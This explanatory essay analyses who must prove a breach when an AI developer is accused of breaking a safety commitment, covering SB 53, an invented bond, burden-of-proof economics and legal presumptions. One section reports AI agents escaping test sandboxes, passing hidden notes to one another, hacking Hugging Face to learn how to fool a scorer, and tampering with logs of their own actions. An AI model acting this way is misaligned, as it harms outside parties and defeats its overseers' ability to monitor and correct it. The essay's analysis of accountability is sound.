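# Burden of proof and access to evidence when an AI developer is accused of breaking a safety commitment

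## What has to be proved when a developer is accused of breaking a safety commitment, and who holds the proof?

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to protect it from theft, and to hold it back or pause work if a test result crosses a stated threshold. A safety commitment is any promise of this sort, wherever the developer makes it. Some commitments appear only on a company's website, but others are written into contracts or backed by a statute, and breaking one of those can cost the developer money.

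The person or group accusing a developer of breaking a safety commitment (the claimant) typically has a suspicion and a few public dates, while the developer has the test results, logs and internal messages that would show what happened. The adjudicator, which may be a court, an arbitrator, an expert panel or a regulator, can act only on what the two sides put forward. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on which facts the claimant must prove and what happens if it can't.

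### Where a promise binds

A company policy binds least, since the company can rewrite it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a recent index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as certain red lines came near. A policy can still carry legal weight if the company misleads people about what it does. For example, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that California's attorney general invoked the state's Unfair Competition Law when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

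A contract is more binding, because the parties can write down what counts as a breach and what it costs. With a bond, the developer sets aside money in advance and forfeits some or all of it once someone establishes a breach.

California has gone further by giving a company's own policy the force of law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties, including publishing a framework and complying with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes the clause under which a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to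 $1 million per violation.

The developer still chooses most of the wording. A claimant has to prove a breach of what the company wrote, so vague language leaves less to breach. The state also sees little of the underlying record. By default, a large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirements, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also excuse a false statement about risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, so a case over one may depend on what people inside the company believed at the time.

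### An invented bond, and the elements of a claim on it

Suppose a developer has posted a $500 million bond. It promises to run a named set of dangerous-capability evaluations on the final model before any internal use, to keep the full transcripts for five years, and to pause if the results cross a stated threshold. An evaluation is a series of tasks for the model, and a transcript is the complete record of what the model received, wrote and did on each task. The bond is 500 times the largest single penalty under SB 53, so the developer will probably contest any claim hard.

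Suppose a claimant alleges that staff began using a new model before the evaluations took place. To collect, the claimant must prove that the promise applied, that the developer did not do what it promised, and that no exception covered the case.

It will often be hard to show that the promise applied. Developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run. If the developer tested a version dated March 1 and staff began using a version dated March 9, it is unclear whether anyone tested the "final model". "Internal use" is also ambiguous. It might or might not include one engineer trying the model for an afternoon, or an automated process using it to grade another model's answers with no human looking. The claimant needs to show that a particular version was used on a particular date in a way that counts.

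The claimant has to prove a negative, that the developer did not do what it promised, without access to the developer's systems. The developer may have skipped the evaluations, run only some of those it named, run them late, or run them on an earlier version of the model. It may also have run them all properly, seen a result over the threshold and carried on.

A developer that breaks its promise to keep transcripts destroys the best evidence of whether it kept its other promises. An outsider can't tell a developer that never ran the evaluations from one that ran them and deleted the files. Either one has broken a term of the bond, but the claimant can argue this only if it knows the transcripts are missing, and the developer holds that information.

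A bond like this needs at least one exception, because running an evaluation is itself an internal use of the model. The developer can therefore reply that the early use was testing. The parties might also have agreed on an emergency exception. In either case, the evidence on whether the exception applied will mostly be messages between the developer's staff.

### The records that bear on each element

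| Record | What it can show | Who creates it | Who can see it | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts | Whether the evaluations ran, when, on which version, and with what result | The developer's testing software, or an outside evaluator's | The evaluation team, and outsiders to whom the developer gives copies | Staff delete bulky files, or a second run overwrites the first |
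| Training logs | Which version was final, and when training stopped | Training software, automatically | Research and infrastructure staff | Staff clear out old runs, or discard the model versions that the logs describe |
| Deployment and access logs | When internal use began, who used the model and for what | Servers and login systems | Security and platform staff, sometimes a cloud provider | Logs expire on a schedule, or engineers rebuild the server |
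| Internal decision memos | Who approved early use, on what ground, and whether anyone invoked an exception | Managers, safety committees, lawyers | The participants and perhaps the board | People decide aloud, or in chats that delete themselves |
| Monitoring alerts | What the developer noticed, and when | Automated monitors and the staff who review them | The security team | Nobody switched the monitor on, or a reviewer closed the alert without a note |

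Most of these losses can happen without bad faith. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviewed litigation over automated systems and found routine data management among the obstacles. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a challenge to a visa refusal, the immigration authorities had been deleting the relevant spreadsheets every day. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers virtual machines on which to search its training data, and partway through, the programs and search results saved on one machine disappeared. The *Times*, which said it had spent over 150 hours gathering the evidence, blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine.

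A developer may also update or retire the version of the model in dispute, and then nobody can repeat the evaluations on it to make up for lost transcripts. Companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to Kodama and Chen. That helps after a recorded incident, but it would do little for a claimant who alleges that the developer never ran an evaluation.

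Even a full set of files may not be enough. Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. In the invented case, a claimant who received the transcripts would still need someone who could tell a serious attempt to elicit a dangerous ability from a half-hearted one.

### Who loses when the evidence is thin

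"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and a party that fails to do so loses on that point before any evidence is weighed. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the adjudicator, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how firmly the adjudicator must be convinced. Civil cases mostly use "more likely than not", meaning an above-even chance. "Clear and convincing" is a higher standard. Courts don't attach an official number to it, but 75% is a reasonable working figure.

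Suppose that in the invented case the accusation is true and made honestly. Training ended on March 1, staff started using the model on March 3, and the evaluations began on March 10. The claimant's only evidence is a conference talk in which an employee mentions using the model "in early March", and the developer's published safety report, which gives good results but no dates. Suppose also that the claimant bears both burdens on every element, as the party bringing a civil claim ordinarily does.

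The talk is some evidence of internal use, so the claimant meets its burden of production on whether the promise applied. But the claimant has no evidence that the evaluations came late, because the safety report shows only that they took place at some point. The developer can therefore win without presenting any evidence.

The claimant will ask for the transcripts. The developer can answer that nobody has shown any reason to think the evaluations were late, and that the transcripts are trade secrets. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because the claimant cannot justify its request without the information it is requesting, and the developer has no duty to disclose anything until it does. They find that cases often stall at this stage, and that where courts did compel disclosure, clear flaws in the system often led to settlement. The disputes that settled may well be the ones with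 the worst flaws, so this finding does not show how often a refusal hides a breach. The cases they discuss in detail also concern matters such as DNA-matching software, insurance claims and copyright. A dispute over a safety commitment would be a new kind of case, though the developer would still control the files.

The claimant might also learn that training ended on March 1 and that the evaluations usually take about a week. Use in early March would then look suspicious, but the developer might have worked fast, or "early March" might mean the 9th. To illustrate with invented numbers, if evidence like this turns up in 60% of cases where the developer broke the promise and 30% of cases where it kept it, the evidence doubles the odds of a breach. An adjudicator who started at even odds would end at two to one, or about 67%, so the claimant would win under "more likely than not" and lose under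 "clear and convincing". An adjudicator who started out believing that only one in five accused developers is in breach would move from odds of one to four to odds of one to two, or about 33%, and the claimant would lose under both standards.

The timestamps on the transcripts would settle the question in minutes, but the claimant in this example loses because it does not have the files. Reading the evidence it does have more carefully would not change the outcome.

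### What outsiders could see of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, copies of the models working through the problems on their own, got onto the internet, left one another messages on an improvised board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

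Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that the company reconstructed the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had a detailed record of what the intruder had done on its machines, but it could not tell which model was behind the attack or whose model it was.

OpenAI had that information but hadn't put it together either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day and said so publicly on July 21. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference,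 adds that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

By OpenAI's account, an agent had left the first note for other agents on May 12, and in late May an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand what the board was, and their engineers unintentionally wiped it when they rebuilt the affected server. This is a real example of the innocent loss in the table above, because the repair was sensible and nobody had yet recognised the board as evidence. Some trace evidently survived, since OpenAI could later date the first note. The agents also posed a less familiar threat to the record. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, told Forlini that the agents had run a large project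 to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

Almost everything the public knows about the internal details of this episode comes from OpenAI or from files it chose to share. METR and Redwood Research did investigate, but the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied covered only July 7 to 13, which left out the signs in May and June. Access to the transcripts still made a difference. OpenAI (2026) stated on July 21 that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. After reading the transcripts, the two groups told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In August, OpenAI also reported that most agents already had the answers. Its full report did not include the prompt its researchers had given the agents, which would bear directly on whether anyone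 had told them to go that far.

SB 53 did not require any of this to be disclosed. KQED reported that the state's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text may be less clear-cut. Kodama and Chen's list of reportable incidents includes a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, with an exception for tests designed to elicit deceptive behavior, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A dispute over whether the incident was reportable would be about that exception, and the prompt would be among the first things a claimant asked for. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, has since called its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

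At the time of KQED's report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED pointed out that the others may have had failures they didn't disclose, since no law required them to tell the public. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed its failure either, Hugging Face would have had its 17,000 log entries but no one to bring a claim against.

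## Who should have to prove the breach, and how firmly?

The claimant in the invented case loses because it has to offer evidence about the date of the evaluations and has none. Courts normally start from that rule, which the contract law scholars Scott and Triantis (2006) describe as a burden on whoever asks the court to change the status quo. A claimant suing for breach of contract has to prove that the contract existed and that the other side failed to perform. The defendant has to produce evidence only on "affirmative defenses", such as a release or a later agreement that cancelled the duty. A developer that says its early use was testing or a response to an emergency might have to prove that as an affirmative defense, depending on how the parties worded the exception.

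Scott and Triantis find the default hard to defend. Commentators usually explain the exceptions by who has the information or which version of events is unusual. Courts apply these reasons so unevenly that neither can serve as a rule.

### The case for making the developer prove compliance

The argument for moving the burden rests mainly on access. The developer has the files, so it can settle the question more cheaply. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, turned this thought into a formula for keeping the cost of lawsuits down. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if the evidence supports it. The other party presents nothing either way, since it would be paying to prove a point that it has already won or can't win. A court that wants the parties to spend as little as possible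 should therefore put the burden on the claimant when

probability of breach × claimant's cost of proving it < probability of compliance × developer's cost of proving it

and on the developer otherwise.

Hay and Spier think claimants usually have the burden of proof because most people obey the law and because discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents, keeps the two sides' costs fairly close. In their example, the claimant's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's and 90% of people comply. The claimant should then have the burden unless the facts that brought the case to court are at least six times as likely after a breach as after compliance, which would mean at least a 40% chance of breach.

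The costs in a dispute over a safety bond would be much further apart. Suppose the developer can retrieve the timestamps for $100,000, while the claimant would spend $2 million on lawyers and experts to obtain and search the files. Under the same formula, the developer would bear the burden once the chance of breach passes about 5%. Much of the claimant's $2 million would go on searching irrelevant files, because the claimant has to ask for every file if it doesn't know which ones matter and doesn't trust the developer to identify them.

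A claimant who can't see the developer's files can't tell a good claim from a bad one, so some true claims will fail if the claimant bears the burden of proof. Hay and Spier's formula leaves out these failures because they assume that both sides know what the evidence would show. If both sides did know, the burden would affect only who pays, and the developer would forfeit exactly when it was in breach.

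Taking the burden off the claimant invites bad claims, though. Hay and Spier point out that a defendant who bears the burden will pay something to avoid the cost of clearing itself, and a claimant who knows this may sue without a case. If clearing itself cost only $100,000, this would be a small problem for a company with a $500 million bond. But the transcripts may contain a model's answers to questions about pathogens, or show rivals how the developer tests, and a developer might pay much more than $100,000 to keep them out of a hearing.

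Another reason to put the burden on the developer is that it chose the wording of its promise. Scott and Triantis discuss *Frigaliment* (1960), in which a buyer contracted for "chicken" and received a lower grade than it expected. The court couldn't tell whether the word covered only the better grade, and it ruled for the seller because the buyer hadn't met its burden of proof. "Final model" and "internal use" are at least as vague as "chicken". The developer gains from every vague phrase in the bond if the claimant has the burden, so putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to write plainly.

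This doesn't show much by itself, because every defendant in a contract case chose its promise and courts still make the claimant prove the breach. Developers can also choose not to promise anything. Companies have already weakened pause pledges that they could have broken with little penalty, and a company that fears losing $500 million because a log file is missing may decide not to post a bond.

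The developer can also document its compliance as it goes along, which the claimant can't do. Courts already use this reasoning elsewhere. Hay and Spier note that a defendant in a debt case must prove that it already paid, since a receipt is easy to produce. American taxpayers generally have the burden in the Tax Court because they know their own finances. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes similar record-keeping in aviation, where standards require a traceable record throughout a piece of software's life, and argues that such documentation lowers a responsible company's exposure to liability. A developer that expected to bear the burden would at least have a motive to keep the record.

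A developer can produce records showing that the evaluations ran, on which version and when, but it can't easily show that nobody used the model before then. It would have to account for every copy and every login, and it may not know the answer itself. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents were the intruders. Scott and Triantis argue more generally that a court can infer little from a party's failure to produce favorable evidence if the party might not have known of any.

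The burden should probably be divided along that line. The developer would have to produce what a compliant developer would have on file, and the claimant would have to produce some evidence of the earlier use. This is enough to change the result in the invented case, because the claimant has the conference talk and the developer has to disclose that its evaluations are dated March 10.

Some scholars would resist even this much because they focus on how the burden affects conduct, not on what it costs in court. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, found that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on incentives. Scott and Triantis illustrate how this could happen with an agent who can perform a contract for $100 or pay $105 for failing to. If she must also spend $10 proving that she performed,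 breaching becomes cheaper, so the burden discourages her from complying.

The size of the tax matters a lot. If a developer can run its evaluations for $20 million and prove that it ran them for another $100,000, the extra cost will hardly affect its decision whether to risk $500 million. The example also assumes that the agent's employer sues only when she has really failed, which requires the employer to know whether she has.

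### How sure the adjudicator should be

Suppose the evidence is in and the adjudicator thinks a breach is 40% likely. Whether to order forfeiture depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let F be the cost of a wrongful forfeiture, where the developer had kept its promise, and M the cost of missing a real breach. If p is the probability of breach, ordering forfeiture has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and refusing it has an expected cost of p × M. Forfeiture is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

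p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful forfeiture has a cost F of 100 and a missed breach has a cost M of 300, the threshold is 100/400, or 25%, so an adjudicator who thinks a breach is 40% likely should order forfeiture. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50% and the adjudicator should refuse. Under this rule, a 75% threshold, the working figure for clear and convincing evidence, makes sense only if a wrongful forfeiture is three times as bad as a missed breach.

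Courts generally treat the two mistakes in a civil case as equally bad. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) collects statements to this effect from judges and textbooks. Justice Harlan, for example, wrote in 1970 that a wrong verdict for the defendant in a private suit for money is in general no more serious than a wrong verdict for the plaintiff. Equal weighting looks doubtful for a safety bond. Wrongly taking $500 million from a developer transfers the money rather than destroying it, but F also includes the legal costs and the promises that other developers then decline to make. M depends on which promise the developer broke. Missing a breach could do great harm if work continued after a model crossed the danger threshold, but probably not if someone deleted a few transcripts a month early. The same bond could reasonably use different thresholds of proof for different promises.

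With a threshold as low as 25%, the more doubtful adjudicator in the earlier example, who ended at about 33%, would order forfeiture. An adjudicator who began at 30% would be over the threshold before seeing any evidence, but the burden of production prevents forfeiture in that case because the claimant would have offered none.

Kaplow's more basic objection to rules of this kind is that they take behavior as given. The adjudicator considers how likely it is that a developer has already broken its promise, but developers know the threshold in advance and respond to it. Lowering it makes punishment likelier for those who do wrong, which deters them. It also makes punishment likelier for those who do nothing wrong, and some of them will give up good activities to avoid the risk, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For him, the best threshold is the one at which a slight further reduction would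 do as much harm through chilling as good through deterrence. That depends on how many people a small change in the threshold would sway, which the error-cost rule leaves out.

Suppose that with a 50% threshold, a developer that breaks its promise has a 40% chance of losing the $500 million, and one that keeps it has a 2% chance. Cutting the threshold to 25% raises these chances to 70% and 6%. The expected loss from breaking the promise would then rise from $200 million to $350 million, and the expected loss from keeping it from $10 million to $30 million. A developer that was going to skip the evaluations would now run them if skipping was worth between $190 million and $320 million to it. But every honest developer with a bond would expect to lose another $20 million, and some wouldn't post one. The change is worthwhile if the benefit from the first group outweighs the harm from the second.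 F and M can't be used to decide this, because they measure only the costs of mistakes in a case already before the adjudicator.

Kaplow uses parking meters to show that judging a legal system only by the cases before it can be misleading. He imagines police who ticket parked cars at random and courts that flip a coin to decide whether to uphold each ticket. Drivers have no reason to pay the meter, so none do, and every driver the courts hold liable is in fact liable. He also shows that a stricter standard of proof can increase the total number of wrongful findings. With bonds, this could happen if a stricter standard persuaded many more developers to post them, so that a larger number of honest developers faced accusations, each with a smaller chance of losing.

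He does not propose a threshold for any particular field, and he admits that the evidence needed to choose one is not readily available. But he says the considerations favor a low threshold for acts that do extreme damage and that people could easily be persuaded not to commit, provided it would deter little good activity. Breaking a promise to pause dangerous work meets the first two conditions. The third is a problem if the bond is voluntary, because a low threshold could deter developers from making the promise at all. A developer that promises nothing has no risk of forfeiture.

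*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007), a working paper by the economists Dominique Demougin and Claude Fluet, defends the ordinary civil standard on incentive grounds. It models courts that see imperfect evidence, which the parties may have distorted. Demougin and Fluet find that "more likely than not" can give people the right incentives to take care, and that when it doesn't, telling courts where to put the burden helps. Kaplow replies to work of this sort that the result holds in a special case, where mistaken liability weakens deterrence but does not discourage legitimate activity. That case is a poor fit for safety commitments, because a company that fears mistaken liability can decline to make them.

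There is also a dispute over what the 50% measures. A claim on the bond has three elements. If each is 70% likely and they are independent, all three together are only about 34% likely, so the claimant is ahead on every element but probably wrong overall. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that the civil standard is better understood as a ratio between the probabilities of the two sides' accounts than as a fixed threshold. If the developer's account is that the evaluations were late but an exception applied, that account is about 15% likely, and the claimant wins because its own is more than twice as likely. This approach would help claimants a good deal, but it would also mean taking $500 million from a developer that probably didn't break its promise, so the bond ought to specify which version of the standard applies.

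### Deposits that the depositor has to earn back

Environmental economists have gone further and proposed a deposit that reverses the burden completely. Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, complained in 1990 that existing regulation led to legal confrontation and government intrusion into the inner workings of firms, and discouraged innovation. Under an assurance bond, a company deposits money before starting an activity that might do serious damage, and bears the cost of the uncertainty until it gets the money back by showing that the damage did not happen.

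Perrings explains in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that uncertainty is a particular problem for activities without precedent, because there are no past outcomes from which to estimate probabilities. The only source of information is research before the activity begins. A company whose money is tied up until it can resolve the uncertainty has a reason to do that research. A developer with a new model is in a similar position, since its dangerous-capability evaluations are research of this kind.

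The United States already requires some potential polluters to show in advance that they could pay for future damage. Boyd reviewed these rules and concluded that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and the recovery of costs, although their design could be better. This is evidence for having the money in place beforehand, but it doesn't test whether the depositor should have to prove that no harm occurred.

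That part of the proposal has obvious weaknesses. A large deposit ties up capital, which a big company can spare more easily than a small one. Setting the amount requires an estimate of the worst case, but the bond exists because nobody can estimate that well. It may be impossible to rule out damage that takes decades to appear or has several possible causes, and the deposit then works as a tax on careful and careless companies alike. An authority that keeps the money whenever doubt remains also has a financial reason not to be convinced.

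Most of these problems are smaller when the bond covers conduct instead of harm. The developer in the invented case then has to show only that it ran certain tests by a certain date, which it can do the same week, rather than that its model never hurt anyone. The holder still has a motive to stay unconvinced, which is a reason not to give forfeited money to whoever decides the claim.

### Writing the burden into the bond

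The parties to a bond can change the default burden and standard of proof. Scott and Triantis found many clauses that address these in an online library of commercial contracts, most commonly in indemnity agreements, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. As of February 2005, 134 of these agreements raised the standard to clear and convincing evidence, and 38 put the burden on the party that would have to pay. DAOU Systems, for example, promised to cover its directors and officers if they had acted in good faith. Its standard agreement presumed that they had, and anyone who disagreed had to prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence.

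Scott and Triantis see this as a compromise. Without the good-faith condition, the company would pay for its directors' self-dealing. With the condition and the usual burden of proof, directors would worry about false accusations and avoid sensible risks. A bond could use the same device with the burden on the developer. For instance, it could require the adjudicator to treat an evaluation as not having taken place unless the developer produces a dated transcript within 30 days of a claim.

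A contract can also move the burden without mentioning it, by settling who will have to sue. A buyer who has already paid must sue to get its money back, and a seller still waiting for payment must sue to collect. If the bank holding the $500 million must pay on the claimant's demand unless a court stops it, the developer has to go to court to block the payment. If the bank pays only after an adjudicator finds a breach, the claimant has to bring the case.

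Construction contracts often make the final payment due when an independent architect certifies the work. The certificate creates a presumption that the builder performed adequately, which the owner can rebut by showing fraud, bias or mistake. An outside evaluator could similarly certify that the named tests ran on the final model. Architects have a reason to be fair because they need a good reputation with both builders and owners. An evaluator whose customers are all developers would have less reason to be fair, and Kierans and colleagues point out that checking a model's safety now falls largely to the developers themselves or to evaluators they hire.

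It is uncertain how far courts would go along with this. Scott and Triantis found no direct authority, but they expect courts to enforce reasonable clauses on the burden of proof, because courts already enforce clauses that take away more of a party's rights. Most courts enforce agreements to give up a jury trial, and most American states let parties shorten the time for bringing a claim if the period is reasonable. But Adams Drafting's *Don’t Use a “Can Reasonably Demonstrate” Standard*, a post on a blog about contract drafting, warns that a court may not let that standard replace its own burden of proof. An arbitrator, whose powers come from the contract, would have less reason to object.

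Two decisions that Scott and Triantis cite are also relevant. In *Raleigh v. Illinois Department of Revenue* (2000), the US Supreme Court treated the burden of proof as part of the substance of a claim, which limits a bankruptcy court's power to move it. A developer's insolvency might therefore not shift the burden back to the claimant. *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921) is less helpful to claimants. An architect had refused to certify a building because of an apparently trivial defect, and the court would not let the builder lose the whole final payment over it. A developer that faced losing all $500 million over one missing transcript out of thousands would cite that case. A bond forfeited in proportion to the breach would be easier to defend.

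### Proving that a model is safe

People also use "burden of proof" to mean that developers should have to show a model is safe before releasing it. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a blog essay on AI governance, objects to treating a model as safe whenever outside testers fail to find a danger. It argues that the worst outcomes would be far worse than a delay of some years, that tests may miss dangers, especially if a model hides them, and that developers have more money and expertise than auditors. It draws a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies supply the evidence.

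The usual reply is that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so the rule, taken literally, would ban AI development, and a looser version might produce nothing but enormous files that large companies can afford to compile. The essay concedes that researchers can't yet say concretely what evidence would be enough, but concludes that developers should work that out and that regulators should err on the side of caution until they do.

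This is a question about future conduct, which Kaplow treats separately. A licensing decision mainly allows or prevents the activity itself, so weighing the cost of wrongly allowing it against the cost of wrongly preventing it is roughly the right approach. He rejects a similar rule for punishing past conduct. The threshold for granting a license could be very high or very low depending on the stakes. An examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than of an ordinary motorist.

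Arguments about whether a model is safe mostly don't apply to whether its developer broke a commitment. A developer can keep every promise and still release a dangerous model, or break a promise by testing a harmless one a week late. The difficulty of proving a model safe doesn't excuse a developer from producing timestamps for its tests. A model's danger is a reason for caution about releasing it, but it isn't evidence that the developer skipped the tests.

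Whether a developer broke its promise and whether its model is safe become the same question if the promise itself is about safety. A developer that promises not to deploy a model unless the risk is acceptable can disprove a breach only by showing that the risk was acceptable, which raises all the difficulties of proving safety. The invented bond avoids this problem by naming the evaluations and stating the threshold.

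The same hearing can involve both punishing a breach and preventing harm. Kaplow mentions that taking away a drunk driver's license does both, and suggests weighing the two effects together. With a bond, the adjudicator can separate them. If it thinks a breach is 40% likely, it could order the developer to stop using the model until the evaluations have run, without taking any of the $500 million.

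## Which facts should shift the burden to the developer?

Dividing the burden of production helps the claimant in the invented case only because an employee happened to mention "early March" in a public talk, and few claimants will have evidence like that. The parties to a bond can instead agree in advance on facts that require the developer to answer. Lawyers call such a rule a presumption.

### How a presumption works

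Under a presumption, once the claimant proves a basic fact that should be fairly easy to prove, the adjudicator must accept a presumed fact that is hard to prove, unless the other side rebuts it. Kierans and colleagues quote an example from the EU's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The basic fact is the amount of computation, and the presumed fact is what the model can do. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than that amount suggests.

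In the invented bond, the basic fact might be that the developer missed a deadline for reporting its evaluations. The presumed fact would be that the developer didn't run those evaluations before internal use, and it could rebut this presumption with dated transcripts.

A presumption is harder to rebut if it shifts the burden of persuasion than if it shifts only the burden of producing evidence. Under *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers civil cases in American federal courts, the party facing the presumption has to produce some evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion doesn't move. If the developer offers no evidence, the judge tells the jury that it may presume the evaluations were late. *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, in the Idaho Rules of Evidence, is firmer, and in that situation the presumed fact "must be deemed proved". If the developer offers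 an engineer's sworn statement that the evaluations ran on March 2, a federal judge can no longer tell the jury that it may presume they were late. The jury may still infer this from the missing report, but the claimant has to persuade it.

Congress chose this weak version over two stronger ones. The committee that drafted the rule wanted presumptions to move the burden of persuasion, because it thought a presumption that vanishes once the other side offers evidence was too "slight and evanescent". The House preferred to let the jury weigh the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate objected that this would confuse juries, and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. Some states still take the drafters' view. In North Dakota, a presumption requires the other party to prove that the presumed fact is false, according to the commentary that the state's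 courts publish with their rule.

Moving the burden of persuasion matters little under some standards of proof and a great deal under others. If the standard is "more likely than not", it changes the result only when the evidence is almost exactly balanced. If the bond requires clear and convincing evidence, at the working figure of 75%, a claimant with the burden must show a 75% chance of breach, while a developer with the burden must get that chance down to 25%. The side without the burden wins every case in between. The bond should therefore state whether its presumptions move the burden of persuasion. Otherwise the answer may depend on where the case is heard, because federal courts apply state law on presumptions to state-law claims, which include most contract claims.

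### Patents on processes that nobody can watch

A patent can cover a way of making something rather than the thing itself. If a rival makes the product abroad, the patent owner can buy it but can't see how it was made. Congress addressed this problem in 1988 by adding section 295 to the patent statute (*Presumption*, U.S. Code, 2021). If the court finds a "substantial likelihood" that the rival used the patented process, and finds that the patent owner made a reasonable effort to learn which process the rival used but failed, the burden of persuasion shifts to the rival, which must establish that it used a different process.

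Syngenta, a maker of farm chemicals, used section 295 against Willowood, which sold a fungicide made in China. One of Syngenta's patents covered making the fungicide with a particular catalyst. Akin Gump's *Burden Shifted to Accused Infringer* (2017) reports that the trial court set the threshold for shifting the burden at less than a preponderance of the evidence but more than a slight possibility. The catalyst was present in the finished product, Willowood didn't explain why, and an expert testified that no other process made commercial sense. The court shifted the burden even though the president of Willowood's supplier denied using the process. The Federal Circuit's *Syngenta Crop Protection, LLC v. Willowood, LLC* (2019) recounts that the jury then found that the defendants hadn't proved the fungicide was made outside the patented range. Willowood's Chinese company still escaped liability.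 The presumption covered only how the fungicide was made, so Syngenta still had to prove that the company had imported it or sold it in the United States, and the jury found that it had done neither.

Courts seldom use Section 295. IPWatchdog's *Section 295's Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020) counted 47 decisions that cited it in over three decades. In one, the patent owner failed because its expert would say only that the supplier's use of the process was "possible". In another, the court first ruled that letters to the defendants were not a reasonable effort, but changed its mind after the patent owner sent a witness to the supplier's factories.

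The congressional reports behind section 295 suggested that patent owners look for impurities in the product that would reveal how it was made. An AI model need not contain any such trace of skipped evaluations, since it may be identical to one that was evaluated. Congress also expected the presumption not to apply where the process was used in the United States and ordinary discovery should be sufficient. An American developer in an American court looks more like that excluded case than like a factory in China. The developer is more like the Chinese factory if the bond sends disputes to an arbitrator who can order little discovery.

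### Pay that employees can't explain

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid its workers individual supplements. Only the employer knew the criteria, and women earned less on average than men, according to the headnote to ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), a report of the 1989 case. A woman could compare average pay but couldn't show which criterion had produced the gap. The European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows a gap in average pay across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that it isn't discriminating.

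A summary by a Czech government office, the Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, explains that the court in *Danfoss* drew on an earlier case, in which it had condemned an opaque recruitment system because the opacity kept national courts from supervising it. The burden in *Danfoss* therefore shifts partly because of secrecy, which an employer can avoid by explaining how it sets pay. A developer is in a similar position if its safety report gives good results but leaves out every date and version number, which it could have included with almost no effort.

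In the later case of *Enderby*, a speech therapist in Britain's health service showed that her mostly female profession earned appreciably less than comparable professions with more men. The employer answered that the rates came from separate collective bargaining and that neither negotiation was biased. According to the case note *Discrimination*, the court held that the burden moves to the employer once a worker has shown apparent discrimination. American law has a related shift for whistleblowers who allege retaliation.

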